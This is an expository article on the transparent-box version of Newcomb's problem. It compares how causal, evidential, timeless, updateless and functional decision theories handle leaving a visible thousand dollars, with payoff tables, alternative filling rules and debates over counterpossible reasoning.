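# One-Boxing with Both Boxes Transparent: Whether to Leave the Thousand Dollars You Can See

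## Newcomb's problem and the version with two transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A chooser can take both of two boxes or only one. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She cannot see into the second box in the original problem, but in the transparent version she sees the $1,000,000 there before she chooses. She knows that the predictor put it there only because it expected her to leave the $1,000. The most common view is that she should take both boxes. A minority of decision theorists think she should leave the $1,000, and much of their disagreement with the others is about whether rationality applies to single acts or to rules for acting.

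William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at Princeton at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published the problem in 1969, and Martin Gardner wrote about it in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973.

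### The original problem

The small box holds $1,000. The big box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the big box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record on people like her has already filled the big box if it expected her to one-box and left it empty if it expected her to two-box. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the big box empty if it expects her to choose at random, such as by tossing a coin. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what the boxes hold.

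| | Big box full | Big box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Causal theorists defend a version of the dominance principle on which a chooser should take the dominant act if her choice cannot causally affect which column she is in. Here it cannot, so by this principle she should take both boxes.

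Causal decision theory (CDT) gives the same answer from a more general rule, which is to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Let *p* be the chooser's probability that the big box is full. Her act doesn't affect *p*, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is larger whatever *p* is.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) instead chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she already knows. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that she one-boxes, the big box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she therefore one-boxes.

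The predictor does not have to be anywhere near that good. Write K for the thousand, M for the million and *q* for the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is then worth *q*M and two-boxing (1 − *q*)M + K, and one-boxing comes out ahead once *q* exceeds ½ + K/2M, which is 0.5005. (This is EDT in its standard form. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each proposed refinements that can lead an evidentialist to two-box after all.)

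David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) traces the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to two kinds of conditional, both true of the same choice. One-boxers rely on indicative conditionals: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers like Lewis rely on counterfactual ones: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both.

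Nozick considered and rejected an obvious way out for the one-boxer, which is to restrict the dominance principle to cases where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the act. They are not independent when a good predictor has filled the boxes. He explained his objection in a reply to readers that Gardner printed as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In his example, a man knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because no choice of career can alter who the man's father is. He concluded that what matters is whether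 the act influences the state, and that evidence about the state is not enough.

But he did not think the example settled Newcomb's problem. He warned that anyone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one must still explain why the unclear one is less clear. He favored two-boxing, with some unease.

Dominance is not quite neutral between decision theories either. To say that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more, one has to imagine the act changing while the prediction stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this is like imagining a working calculator that shows a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. On their view, every decision theory has its own idea of what to hold fixed, and so its own notion of dominance, and appealing to the causal notion merely restates CDT. Some two-boxers have given up the principle too. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells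 offer counterexamples to causal dominance and then defend two-boxing on a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to an act's actual value.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 would take only the big box and 37 would take both, while the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers slightly favour taking both, by 39% to 31% in a 2020 survey.

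### Both boxes transparent

Two-boxers have long liked a case between the standard problem and the transparent version, in which an onlooker can see into the big box but the chooser cannot. In Nozick's reply in Gardner's column, the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a friend who can look in from behind but has no way to signal. Whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing, the onlooker can see that the chooser would gain a thousand by taking both boxes. The case puts some pressure on the one-boxer, but an evidentialist can reply that the chooser has to act on what she knows, and she doesn't have the onlooker's information.

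In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see what is in both boxes. Under the standard filling rule, the predictor fills the big box if and only if it expects her to leave the small box behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The rule doesn't depend on what she would do if the big box were empty, so if she finds it empty, she can take the thousand dollars without making the prediction false. Other filling rules are possible, but they make for different problems. The predictor is very reliable but not infallible, so she might conceivably still take both boxes when they are full.

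Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, finds versions in which the chooser knows the contents first in a line of writers beginning with Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978. Their paper also gave one of the first full statements of CDT. The version with this filling rule comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), where he defended one-boxing. Roughly, he held that one can sensibly act for the sake of what would be true if one acted that way, even if the act does not cause it. The name "the Transparent Newcomb Problem" came into general use later. Yudkowsky and Soares use it and credit the problem to Drescher.

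To see what the change does to the two theories, it helps to have their formulas side by side. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write U for the payoff, D for the decision and Obs for whatever the chooser has observed. Each theory then picks the act *d* with the highest expected payoff, calculated in its own way:

- EDT: E[U | D = *d*, Obs = *o*]
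- CDT: E[U | do(D = *d*), Obs = *o*]

The "do" marks an intervention. A follower of CDT imagines setting her act directly and changes only what the act would cause. A follower of EDT updates on her act as evidence. In the original problem, her act is strong evidence about the contents of a box she cannot see. In the transparent problem, *o* already includes the fact that the big box is full, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. If she imagines learning that she takes both boxes, she will conclude that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, since she can see the million in front of her.

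So the two formulas now give the same numbers. With both boxes full, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. With the big box empty, the figures are $1,000 and nothing. Followers of either theory take both boxes whatever they see. (For EDT this assumes that she gives at least some probability to two-boxing; the theory has nothing to calculate for an act she is certain she will not perform.)

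A competent predictor can work this out too. It expects a follower of CDT or EDT to take both boxes if she sees both full, so it leaves the big box empty. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, she sees two full boxes in about one game in a hundred and gets only the thousand in the rest. The evidentialist usually wins the million in the original problem but usually misses it here, because she can see what is in both boxes.

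Wells calculates that loss in dollars. In a variant he calls Viewcomb, the chooser may look into the big box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an evidentialist who does not look will one-box and expects $900,000. If she looks, she will two-box whatever she sees, so she expects only $101,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. A causalist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she would look for free rather than pay the fee.

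Someone who looks and then one-boxes regardless does better than either of them, and Wells calls this behaviour insane. His example is a person who sees that the big box is empty and still takes only that box. The criticism is fair in Viewcomb, where the predictor considers only whether she one-boxes or two-boxes. It doesn't apply to the one-boxer in the standard transparent problem, who can take the thousand whenever the big box is empty and has to defend leaving it only when both boxes are full.

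One-boxing is harder to defend when both boxes are transparent. The chooser sees $1,001,000 and can take all of it or leave $1,000 behind. She has no probability to estimate, and the predictor's record no longer bears on anything she is unsure of, because she can see what is in each box. In the original problem, a one-boxer could at least say she was giving up the thousand in exchange for good news about the million. Here the million is hers whichever she chooses. Both of Lewis's kinds of "if" now favor taking both boxes, since she will be a thousand dollars richer if she does and would be a thousand dollars poorer if she did not. Her reason for leaving the small box therefore cannot be that leaving it will get her something, or even that it is a sign of something good she has yet to discover.

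### Acts and policies

The one-boxer replies that the objector should judge the chooser's policy, a rule that fixes an action for each thing she might observe, rather than her act on its own after she has seen the boxes. In the original problem she has nothing to observe, so her two possible policies are the same as her two possible acts. With transparent boxes she has four possible policies, since she may take one box or both if she sees the big box full, and one box or both if she sees it empty.

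Now compare two of these policies before the predictor has acted, assuming it predicts correctly. A chooser whose policy is to one-box if she sees the big box full will find it full and leave with $1,000,000. A chooser whose policy is to take both boxes whether the big box is full or empty will find it empty and leave with $1,000. The first policy is therefore better by $999,000, even though taking both boxes is still the better act by $1,000 once both are full. The two sides dispute which of these comparisons should guide the chooser once she is looking at the money.

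Many people seem to reason about policies without having a theory of them. In his blog post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same argument supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, a case in which EDT favours taking both.

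A two-boxer can accept much of what the students said. If a follower of CDT hears about the game before the predictor examines her and can bind herself to one-box, she should, because doing so at that point causes the predictor to fill the box. The same goes for a follower of EDT. But binding oneself is a separate act from choosing whether to take one box or both, done earlier and with its own payoff. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the chooser has to understand the whole situation and have the chance to commit before she learns what the boxes hold. Someone who first hears of the game while standing in front of two full boxes has had neither. She can agree that it would have been wise to bind herself earlier and still ask why she should give up a thousand dollars now.

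Three related theories imply that she should act as the good policy requires, even if she never bound herself to it. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, requires her to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, requires her to choose the policy that would have looked best before she observed anything. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017 to cover the ideas of both, requires her to choose the best output for her decision function, the fixed rule that maps her beliefs and aims to an action.

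MacDermott and colleagues show how such a theory differs from the other two. Their formula for FDT is E[U | do(D̃ = *d̃*)], where D̃ stands for the rule by which the chooser decides, and *d̃* for a particular rule she might follow. The formula intervenes on the rule instead of the act, and it omits the term for what she has observed. They call this omission updatelessness and attribute the one-boxing to it. FDT also relies on an unusual, logical notion of causation, under which a chooser's decision can determine what an exact copy of her does elsewhere. One-boxing in the transparent problem doesn't depend on that notion, because a follower of CDT who chose among rules, and did not update on seeing the full box, would also leave the thousand dollars behind.

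## Two full boxes: how leaving the thousand behind comes out ahead

Even a chooser who made no prior commitment can work out, while looking at two full boxes, that she should leave the thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares show how by following three imaginary people through the problem. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. All three understand the game and care only about the money, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. They differ in what they imagine changing when they ask what would happen if they chose differently.

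### Eve, Carl and Fiona

Each of them starts with a model of the situation and builds a hypothetical for each act, showing how things would stand if he or she performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The chooser uses them to decide and doesn't have to believe them. He or she works out the expected payoff in each one and performs the act with the higher payoff.

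Eve updates on the sight of the full box first, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes.

Carl gets the same two figures from the CDT formula, which Yudkowsky and Soares write as

E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

Here *a* is the act, V the payoff and *x* whatever he has observed. To apply the formula he needs a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. He sets Act to one-boxing, follows the arrows from it, and recalculates everything he reaches. An arrow runs from his act to his payoff, but none runs to the big box. The box therefore stays full whichever act he considers, so he takes the extra thousand.

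Fiona chooses the *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

P stands for her probabilities and G for her graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of her decision function given P, G and the observation *x*. She supposes that this function returns the action *a* for *x*, and works out what she could then expect to win.

Carl varies a physical fact, what his body does, while Fiona varies a logical one, what her function returns. They also use the observation *x* differently in their formulas. Carl holds it fixed in every hypothetical, whereas Fiona uses it to specify which variable she varies. Her model has one variable for her function's output on seeing the big box full and another for its output on seeing the box empty. When she sees it full, she varies the first and leaves the second alone.

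So Fiona does use her eyes. What she sees tells her which output she is now choosing, but she doesn't write "the big box is full" into her hypotheticals. (At one point the paper prints her formula for this case with the full box as an extra condition. That must be a slip, because the general rule has no such term and her calculation includes cases in which the box is empty.)

In her graph, the prediction determines which of the two outputs controls her body. If the predictor expects her to one-box on seeing a full box, it fills the box, and her output for "full" settles what she does. If it expects her to two-box, she finds the box empty, and her output for "empty" settles it instead. Write *r* for the probability she gives to taking the thousand when the big box is empty. Her two hypotheticals are then as follows:

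- **Her function returns "one-box" for a full box.** With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it errs, she faces an empty box, and she gets $1,000 with probability *r*. The total is $990,000 + *r* × $10.
- **Her function returns "two-box" for a full box.** With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this, leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability *r*. With probability 0.01 it errs and she gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + *r* × $990.

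(The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) The right value of *r* is 1, because under the standard filling rule Fiona loses nothing by taking the thousand when the big box is empty. One-boxing on a full box is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. Even if Fiona is wrong about *r*, one-boxing is worth at least $979,010 more for any value between 0 and 1.

She leaves the small box behind. A predictor that can follow her reasoning will expect this and fill the big box, so she usually sees a million dollars in it.

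Why doesn't Fiona change her mind at the last moment, when she knows she is a one-boxer and can see the million? Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of this question for the original problem, and their answer applies here too. For Fiona to take both boxes, her function would have to return "two-box" for exactly this input, and in the hypothetical where it does, the big box is probably empty. A last-minute change of mind would be her function's output, which is what the predictor was forecasting. Fiona can reason this way without thinking that her choice sends a signal into the past.

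### What the prediction depends on

Carl would say that Fiona assumes the crucial step without justifying it, because she lets the prediction change along with her output. Yudkowsky and Soares justify this step with a relation they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so someone who reads one display can infer the other, even though neither calculator affects the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say the calculators agree for logical rather than causal reasons, and they assume the two would still agree even when they imagine the function giving a different result.

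Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A mere correlation doesn't qualify. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink.

On this view the predictor has a model of Fiona, perhaps a mental picture or a computer simulation, that acts as something like a second calculator, and it bases its forecast on that model. If the model is imperfect, the forecast still depends on her decision, but less strongly. (A forecast based on some outward sign of her type might not depend on her decision at all.) FDT uses subjunctive dependence the way CDT uses causal dependence. A follower of either theory imagines changing one thing and everything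 that depends on it, and holds the rest fixed.

The last part of that rule keeps Fiona from imagining whatever would suit her. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) illustrates this with a blackmail letter. The piece is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the FDT paper. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in either of two cases: she has no termites and would pay on getting the letter, or she has termites and would refuse. She receives the letter.

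Eve pays, because once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that she has no termites. Fiona refuses, because the output of her decision function affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If *t* is the chance of termites, a homeowner who would pay can expect to lose *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000, while one who would refuse can expect to lose *t* × $1,000,000. When Fiona compares paying with refusing, she lets the letter's arrival vary but holds the termites fixed. In the two-box problem, the million corresponds to the letter, since it is there because of what the predictor expects her to do when she sees it.

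### How accurate the predictor has to be

The figure of 99% makes one-boxing look safer than it needs to. Let *a* be the chance that a one-boxer finds the big box full, and *b* the chance that a two-boxer does. The labels refer to what each would do on seeing it full, and both take the thousand if it is empty. Their expected winnings are

- one-boxer: *a*M + (1 − *a*)K
- two-boxer: *b*(M + K) + (1 − *b*)K = *b*M + K

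The one-boxer does better when *a*(M − K) > *b*M, which is the same as

*b*/*a* < 1 − K/M

For prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, the right-hand side is 0.999, so one-boxing is the better policy unless two-boxers find the box full at least 99.9% as often as one-boxers do.

Only the ratio between the rates at which the predictor fills the box for each group matters, so one-boxers can come out ahead even if it rarely fills the box. Suppose it does so for 1% of one-boxers and 0.5% of two-boxers. Nearly everyone in both groups leaves with a thousand dollars, but the one-boxers average $10,990 and the two-boxers $6,000.

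If the predictor has the same accuracy *q* for both types, then *a* = *q* and *b* = 1 − *q*. The condition becomes *q* > M/(2M − K), or a little over 50.025%. This is lower than the 50.05% an evidentialist needs in the original problem, because a one-boxer there always gives up the thousand, while with transparent boxes she gives it up only when she can see the million.

These chances are hard to infer from a track record. In Gibbard and Harper's early version of the problem, which Yudkowsky quotes, a million people were tested and 1% found the million. Of those 10,000 people, all but 100 left the thousand dollars they could see. These figures don't show whether one-boxing pays, because nobody knows how many of the 990,000 people with empty boxes would also have left the thousand if they had found the million. If half of all the subjects were one-boxers, then 1.98% of one-boxers found the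 million and only 0.02% of two-boxers did, so one-boxing was a much better policy. If 99% were one-boxers, both types found the million exactly 1% of the time. In that case the predictor showed no skill, and the two-boxers came out $10 ahead on average.

Even when the two sides agree on *a* and *b*, they interpret them differently. Suppose 1,000 people of each type face the 99% predictor. About 990 of the one-boxers see a full box and leave with $1,000,000, and the other 10 leave with $1,000. About 10 of the two-boxers leave with $1,001,000, and the other 990 with $1,000. Among people who saw a full box, two-boxers get $1,000 more, and among those who saw an empty one, both types get the same. But across everyone, one-boxers get $979,010 more on average, because far more of them saw a full box.

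Schwarz, who had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, accepts in his commentary on it, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that both comparisons can be made. He says an engineer building a chooser might reasonably look at how well it would do over its lifetime, including which problems it would end up facing. But to judge a decision theory, he would rather put its followers and their rivals in the same situation, however it arose, and see who does better. CDT wins here by that test, though he admits he cannot prove his test is the better one. Fiona would object that the two types of people rarely see the same thing because of how they would respond to it. Holding what they see fixed therefore removes the main effect of their policies from the comparison.

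### Two routes to the same answer

TDT and UDT both lead to one-boxing here, but they treat the sight of the full box differently. Under UDT, the chooser ranks her four policies without updating on it. With the 99% predictor, the ranking looks like this:

| If the big box is full | If the big box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
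| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

She picks the top row. When she finds the box full, she reads off the first column and leaves the thousand.

A follower of TDT does update on what she sees, so she believes that the big box is full. But she also reasons that if her decision procedure had returned "take both", the predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. She can accept this without doubting that the box is full, just as someone looking at a healthy plant can say that it would be dead if she had not watered it. She uses the observation to form her picture of the actual world, then changes part of that picture when she supposes a different decision.

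That order matters. A theory that MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT also uses logical causation, but someone who follows it keeps what she sees fixed in every hypothetical. She takes both boxes, because no supposition about her algorithm can empty a box she sees is full. A follower of TDT one-boxes because she lets the supposition override what she sees wherever what she sees depends on her algorithm.

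TDT and UDT differ when she has learned something that does not depend on her algorithm. In counterfactual mugging, a well-known example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks her for $100. On heads it pays her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Under UDT she pays, because a policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. Under TDT she keeps her $100, because she knows that the coin landed tails and no output of hers would have made it land heads. With the two boxes, the only fact she has learned that bears on her choice is the content of the box, which does depend on her algorithm.

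Fiona's procedure is closer to UDT. She chooses a single output rather than a whole policy, but she leaves her observations out of her hypotheticals. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a version that ranks whole policies. As far as they can tell, the two versions give different answers only in problems with several agents.

### Imagining an empty box while looking at a full one

Fiona turns down a thousand dollars because of a hypothetical in which the million is missing, though she can see that it is there. Schwarz finds this bizarre, because Fiona's theory makes her knowledge of what is in the box irrelevant.

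Schwarz's objection has to be that Fiona imagines a difference in the contents of the box, which her act can't affect. It can't just be that she imagines something false, because everyone who weighs two acts imagines at least one she won't perform. Fiona would agree that her act can't affect the contents but reply that they still depend on her decision function. So the objection leads back to whether anyone can make good sense of subjunctive dependence.

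The critics have a stronger point here, because a mathematical function can only return what it does return. If Fiona's function returns "one-box" for a full box, then supposing that it returns "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and Schwarz knows of no good model for reasoning with the ones Fiona needs. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if her function returned "two-box", the big box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The supposition might also conflict with her probabilities, since she is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false.

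Schwarz also asks whether a function that returned something different for one problem would still return the same things for other problems. Fiona assumes it would, because she varies her output for a full box and leaves her output for an empty one alone. The assumption is harmless in this case, since changing what she does with an empty box could shift the totals by $990 at most, and the gap between them is nearly a million dollars. In other problems, what she ought to do could depend on the answer.

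Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They drew Fiona's graph by hand from the description of the problem, and they know of no general method for inferring such a graph from observation and experiment, as Judea Pearl's methods allow for causes. They are not sure that Pearl's framework can be adapted to do this. MacDermott and colleagues say more bluntly that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could find out what she needs to know.

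Yudkowsky and Soares defend themselves by repeating their comparison with the calculator. When Carl imagines changing his act but not the prediction, they argue, he is imagining something just as impossible. MIRI's exchange adds that a deterministic chooser will perform only one of the acts she considers, so all her other hypotheticals are impossible in some sense, whatever theory she follows. Soares concludes that the real question is which impossibilities to imagine.

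Schwarz rejects the comparison with calculators. He says that a causalist who imagines two-boxing also imagines that his decision function returns "two-box", so in the imagined case the predictor has made a mistake. A predictor that is wrong once in a hundred games can make that mistake, so Schwarz seems to be right on this point. The charge against Carl would be stronger if the predictor were infallible, because his hypotheticals would then contradict the description of the game. Yudkowsky had already conceded in 2010 that followers of TDT imagine impossible worlds too. He claimed only that they don't know which of these worlds are impossible as long as further thought might still change their decision.

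But perhaps Fiona doesn't need the impossible supposition. Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most human choosers don't. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually use, which could not have had other outputs. It can also mean whichever algorithm I use, just as "the winner of the race" can mean whoever wins. I could have used a different algorithm, so in this second sense I can suppose that my algorithm returns "two-box" without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the chooser suppose she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

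Kocurek thinks the harder supposition is needed only for someone who is certain which function she uses and would remain certain of it under the supposition. Almost no humans are in that position, though an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be. Even then, he does not think the problem is hopeless, because philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles. On the one he prefers, the reasoner reinterprets the words of the supposition, so she doesn't have to describe an impossible world. He leaves open which account is best and how an agent should choose among the many possible reinterpretations.

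Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar shortcut and thought it would not help. If Fiona imagines using another function, she must also imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function had behaved differently, because her actual function is the one it modelled. This brings the impossibility back. Their argument has more force when the other party is a distant copy of her, which no change in her would affect, than when the predictor examines her in person. In that case, if she had used another function all along, the predictor would have examined someone who used it, and its forecast would have been different for ordinary causal reasons.

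An experiment could tell Fiona what she needs to know about the two boxes. MacDermott and colleagues explain how a researcher could learn the model that an updateless causalist needs by assigning decision rules to people at random and recording what happens to them. In the transparent problem, the researcher would give each subject a rule for full boxes before the predictor examines her. The results would provide *a* and *b* directly, without the guesswork that Gibbard and Harper's statistics require. A causalist could instead propose waiting until both boxes are full and then deciding at random whether each subject takes one box or both. With the 99% predictor, the experiment on rules would favour one-boxing by $979,010, while the experiment on acts would favour two-boxing by $1,000.

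Both sides can predict both results, so neither experiment will change anyone's mind. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd for someone who already has the million to pass up another thousand because people who pass it up tend to become millionaires. Later critics have turned that reaction into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which anyone who is certain what each option pays should take the larger sum.

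Yudkowsky distrusts the feeling that a choice is absurd, because a person's existing way of deciding produces that feeling. He imagines a woman called Abby whose brain has a fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. She will choose an "eight percent chance of winning $100" over a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", and any other choice feels absurd to her. She can still discover the fault by asking how much money people who decide differently end up with. Yudkowsky thinks two-boxers should ask the same question about themselves.

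The example shows that a feeling of absurdity can mislead, but it doesn't show that two-boxers have a fault like Abby's. Her rule costs her money in the situation where she applies it, and she would be richer if someone changed her choice. If someone changed the choice of a two-boxer facing two full boxes, the two-boxer would lose a thousand dollars.

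## The chooser who wants to prove the predictor wrong

Some choosers might care more about proving the predictor wrong than about the money. Such a chooser could plan to take both boxes if the big box is full, and only the big box if it is empty. With transparent boxes, she can infer the prediction from the big box and do the opposite. She couldn't do this in the original problem, because nothing she sees there reveals the prediction.

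Suppose the predictor must forecast what the chooser will actually do, and fills the big box if and only if it expects her to one-box.

| The predictor expects | The big box is | The contrarian | The forecast is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | Takes both boxes | Wrong |
| Two-boxing | Empty | Takes only the empty box | Wrong |

A cleverer predictor would be no better at predicting this chooser. The same trick is used in the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. The proof constructs a program that gets a prediction of its own behavior and then does the opposite.

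Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, call this chooser a defier. They conclude that the version where she looks first is incoherent, because the predictor is supposed to be right 99% of the time and can never be right about her. They are one-boxers, but some two-boxers agree. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, says such versions are "not entirely coherent" and notes that the prediction can now affect the choice, which it can't do in the original problem. If someone instead plans to one-box if the box is full and take both if it is empty, either prediction about her would come true, so the predictor has no basis for preferring one.

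The standard filling rule avoids both difficulties, because the predictor considers only what the chooser would do with a full box. The contrarian would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves the big box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor made no forecast about what she would do with an empty box, so her one-boxing doesn't prove it wrong, though she may feel that it does.

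If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the contrarian will occasionally find the box full and prove the predictor wrong. But an ordinary two-boxer will do so just as often and will also collect the thousand in all the other games, so the contrarian earns $990 less on average.

### Three filling rules

The predictor could use other conditions. Under what might be called the empty-box rule, it fills the big box if it expects her to one-box on seeing it *empty*. Under an unconditional rule, it fills the box only if it expects her to one-box whatever she sees. Here are the expected winnings of all four policies, for a predictor that is 99% accurate about whichever condition it uses:

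| If full | If empty | Standard rule | Empty-box rule | Unconditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |

Under the empty-box rule, the contrarian's plan is the best of the four. She would leave the thousand dollars if the big box were empty, so she usually finds it full, and then she has no reason to leave anything behind. A follower of UDT would adopt the same plan. Choosing by policy means being willing to give up money in whichever situation the prediction is about. Under the standard rule, that is the situation with two full boxes, but under other rules it may not be, so choosing by policy does not always mean leaving the thousand when both boxes are full.

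A chooser who isn't sure which rule the predictor uses should one-box whatever she sees. Under the standard rule, this costs her only $10 on average compared with the best policy, because she rarely finds the box empty. Under either of the other rules, she gains $979,010 over someone who takes the thousand when the box is empty. She should therefore one-box even when the box is empty if she gives the other two rules a combined probability of more than about 1 in 98,000.

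A contributor to the online discussion *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* recommends one-boxing even when the box is visibly empty. This sounds absurd, but the contributor's reason is that a person who can really do this never has to. Another contributor objects that if the predictor is never wrong, a one-boxer with an empty box is a contradiction, and that people ought to change their behaviour when they get new evidence. Both have a point, but they seem to be assuming the unconditional rule rather than the standard one.

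Viger and colleagues suggest a different repair in a footnote. They assume that contrarians are rare and that the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box for anyone whose choice depends on what she sees. They say one-boxing is still the best strategy, and the arithmetic supports this. If the predictor fills the box half the time for such people, the contrarian and the person with the reverse plan each average $500,500, while someone who always one-boxes still averages $990,000.

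### A predictor that cannot be wrong

All these figures allow for some error. If error is impossible and the standard rule applies, a chooser who sees a full box must one-box, so she may seem to have nothing left to decide. One commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, an online essay about this case, says that she will one-box and justify it to herself however she needs to.

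But even if it is already a fact that she will leave the thousand, she will leave it because of her own deliberation, which the predictor foresaw. Viger and colleagues argue that a rational person's choice can be free without being independent of her past, though they accept that some stricter notions of free will are incompatible with such a predictor. The more serious difficulty is that, to ask whether she would do better by taking both boxes, she has to imagine a situation that the description of the problem excludes.

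The author had earlier proposed to deal with this by erasing the observation. Since no two-boxer can ever see a full box, the theorist drops the information that the box is full and then compares the two kinds of chooser. One-boxers find a million and two-boxers find an empty box, so one-boxing wins. The essay abandons this formulation because it seems to require the chooser to forget what she can see. It instead weakens the assumption "she sees a full box" to "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". A two-boxer satisfies the weaker assumption, because the predictor can simulate her in front of a full box and then leave the real one empty.

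Another commenter wrote a short computer program to show that this outcome is consistent. The author agreed but replied that the usual statement of the problem puts the chooser herself in front of the full box, so anyone who reinterprets it needs to justify doing so. The essay offers a modest justification, that which assumption to relax is a matter of social convention rather than mathematics.

A two-boxer should not accept that convention. She could instead relax the assumption that the predictor is perfect and keep the assumption that the box is full. A real person could then see two full boxes and take both without contradiction. So erasing the observation doesn't give the one-boxer an independent argument. Whether the million is there becomes an open question again only because the theorist chose to relax the assumption that the chooser really sees it.

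Most theorists do allow a small error rate, partly for realism. Neal declines to discuss a perfect predictor of human beings because he doesn't see how one could exist, or how anyone could be certain of having met one. (He thinks a program on an ordinary digital computer would be different, since a predictor could copy it and run the copy faster in an identical artificial environment.)

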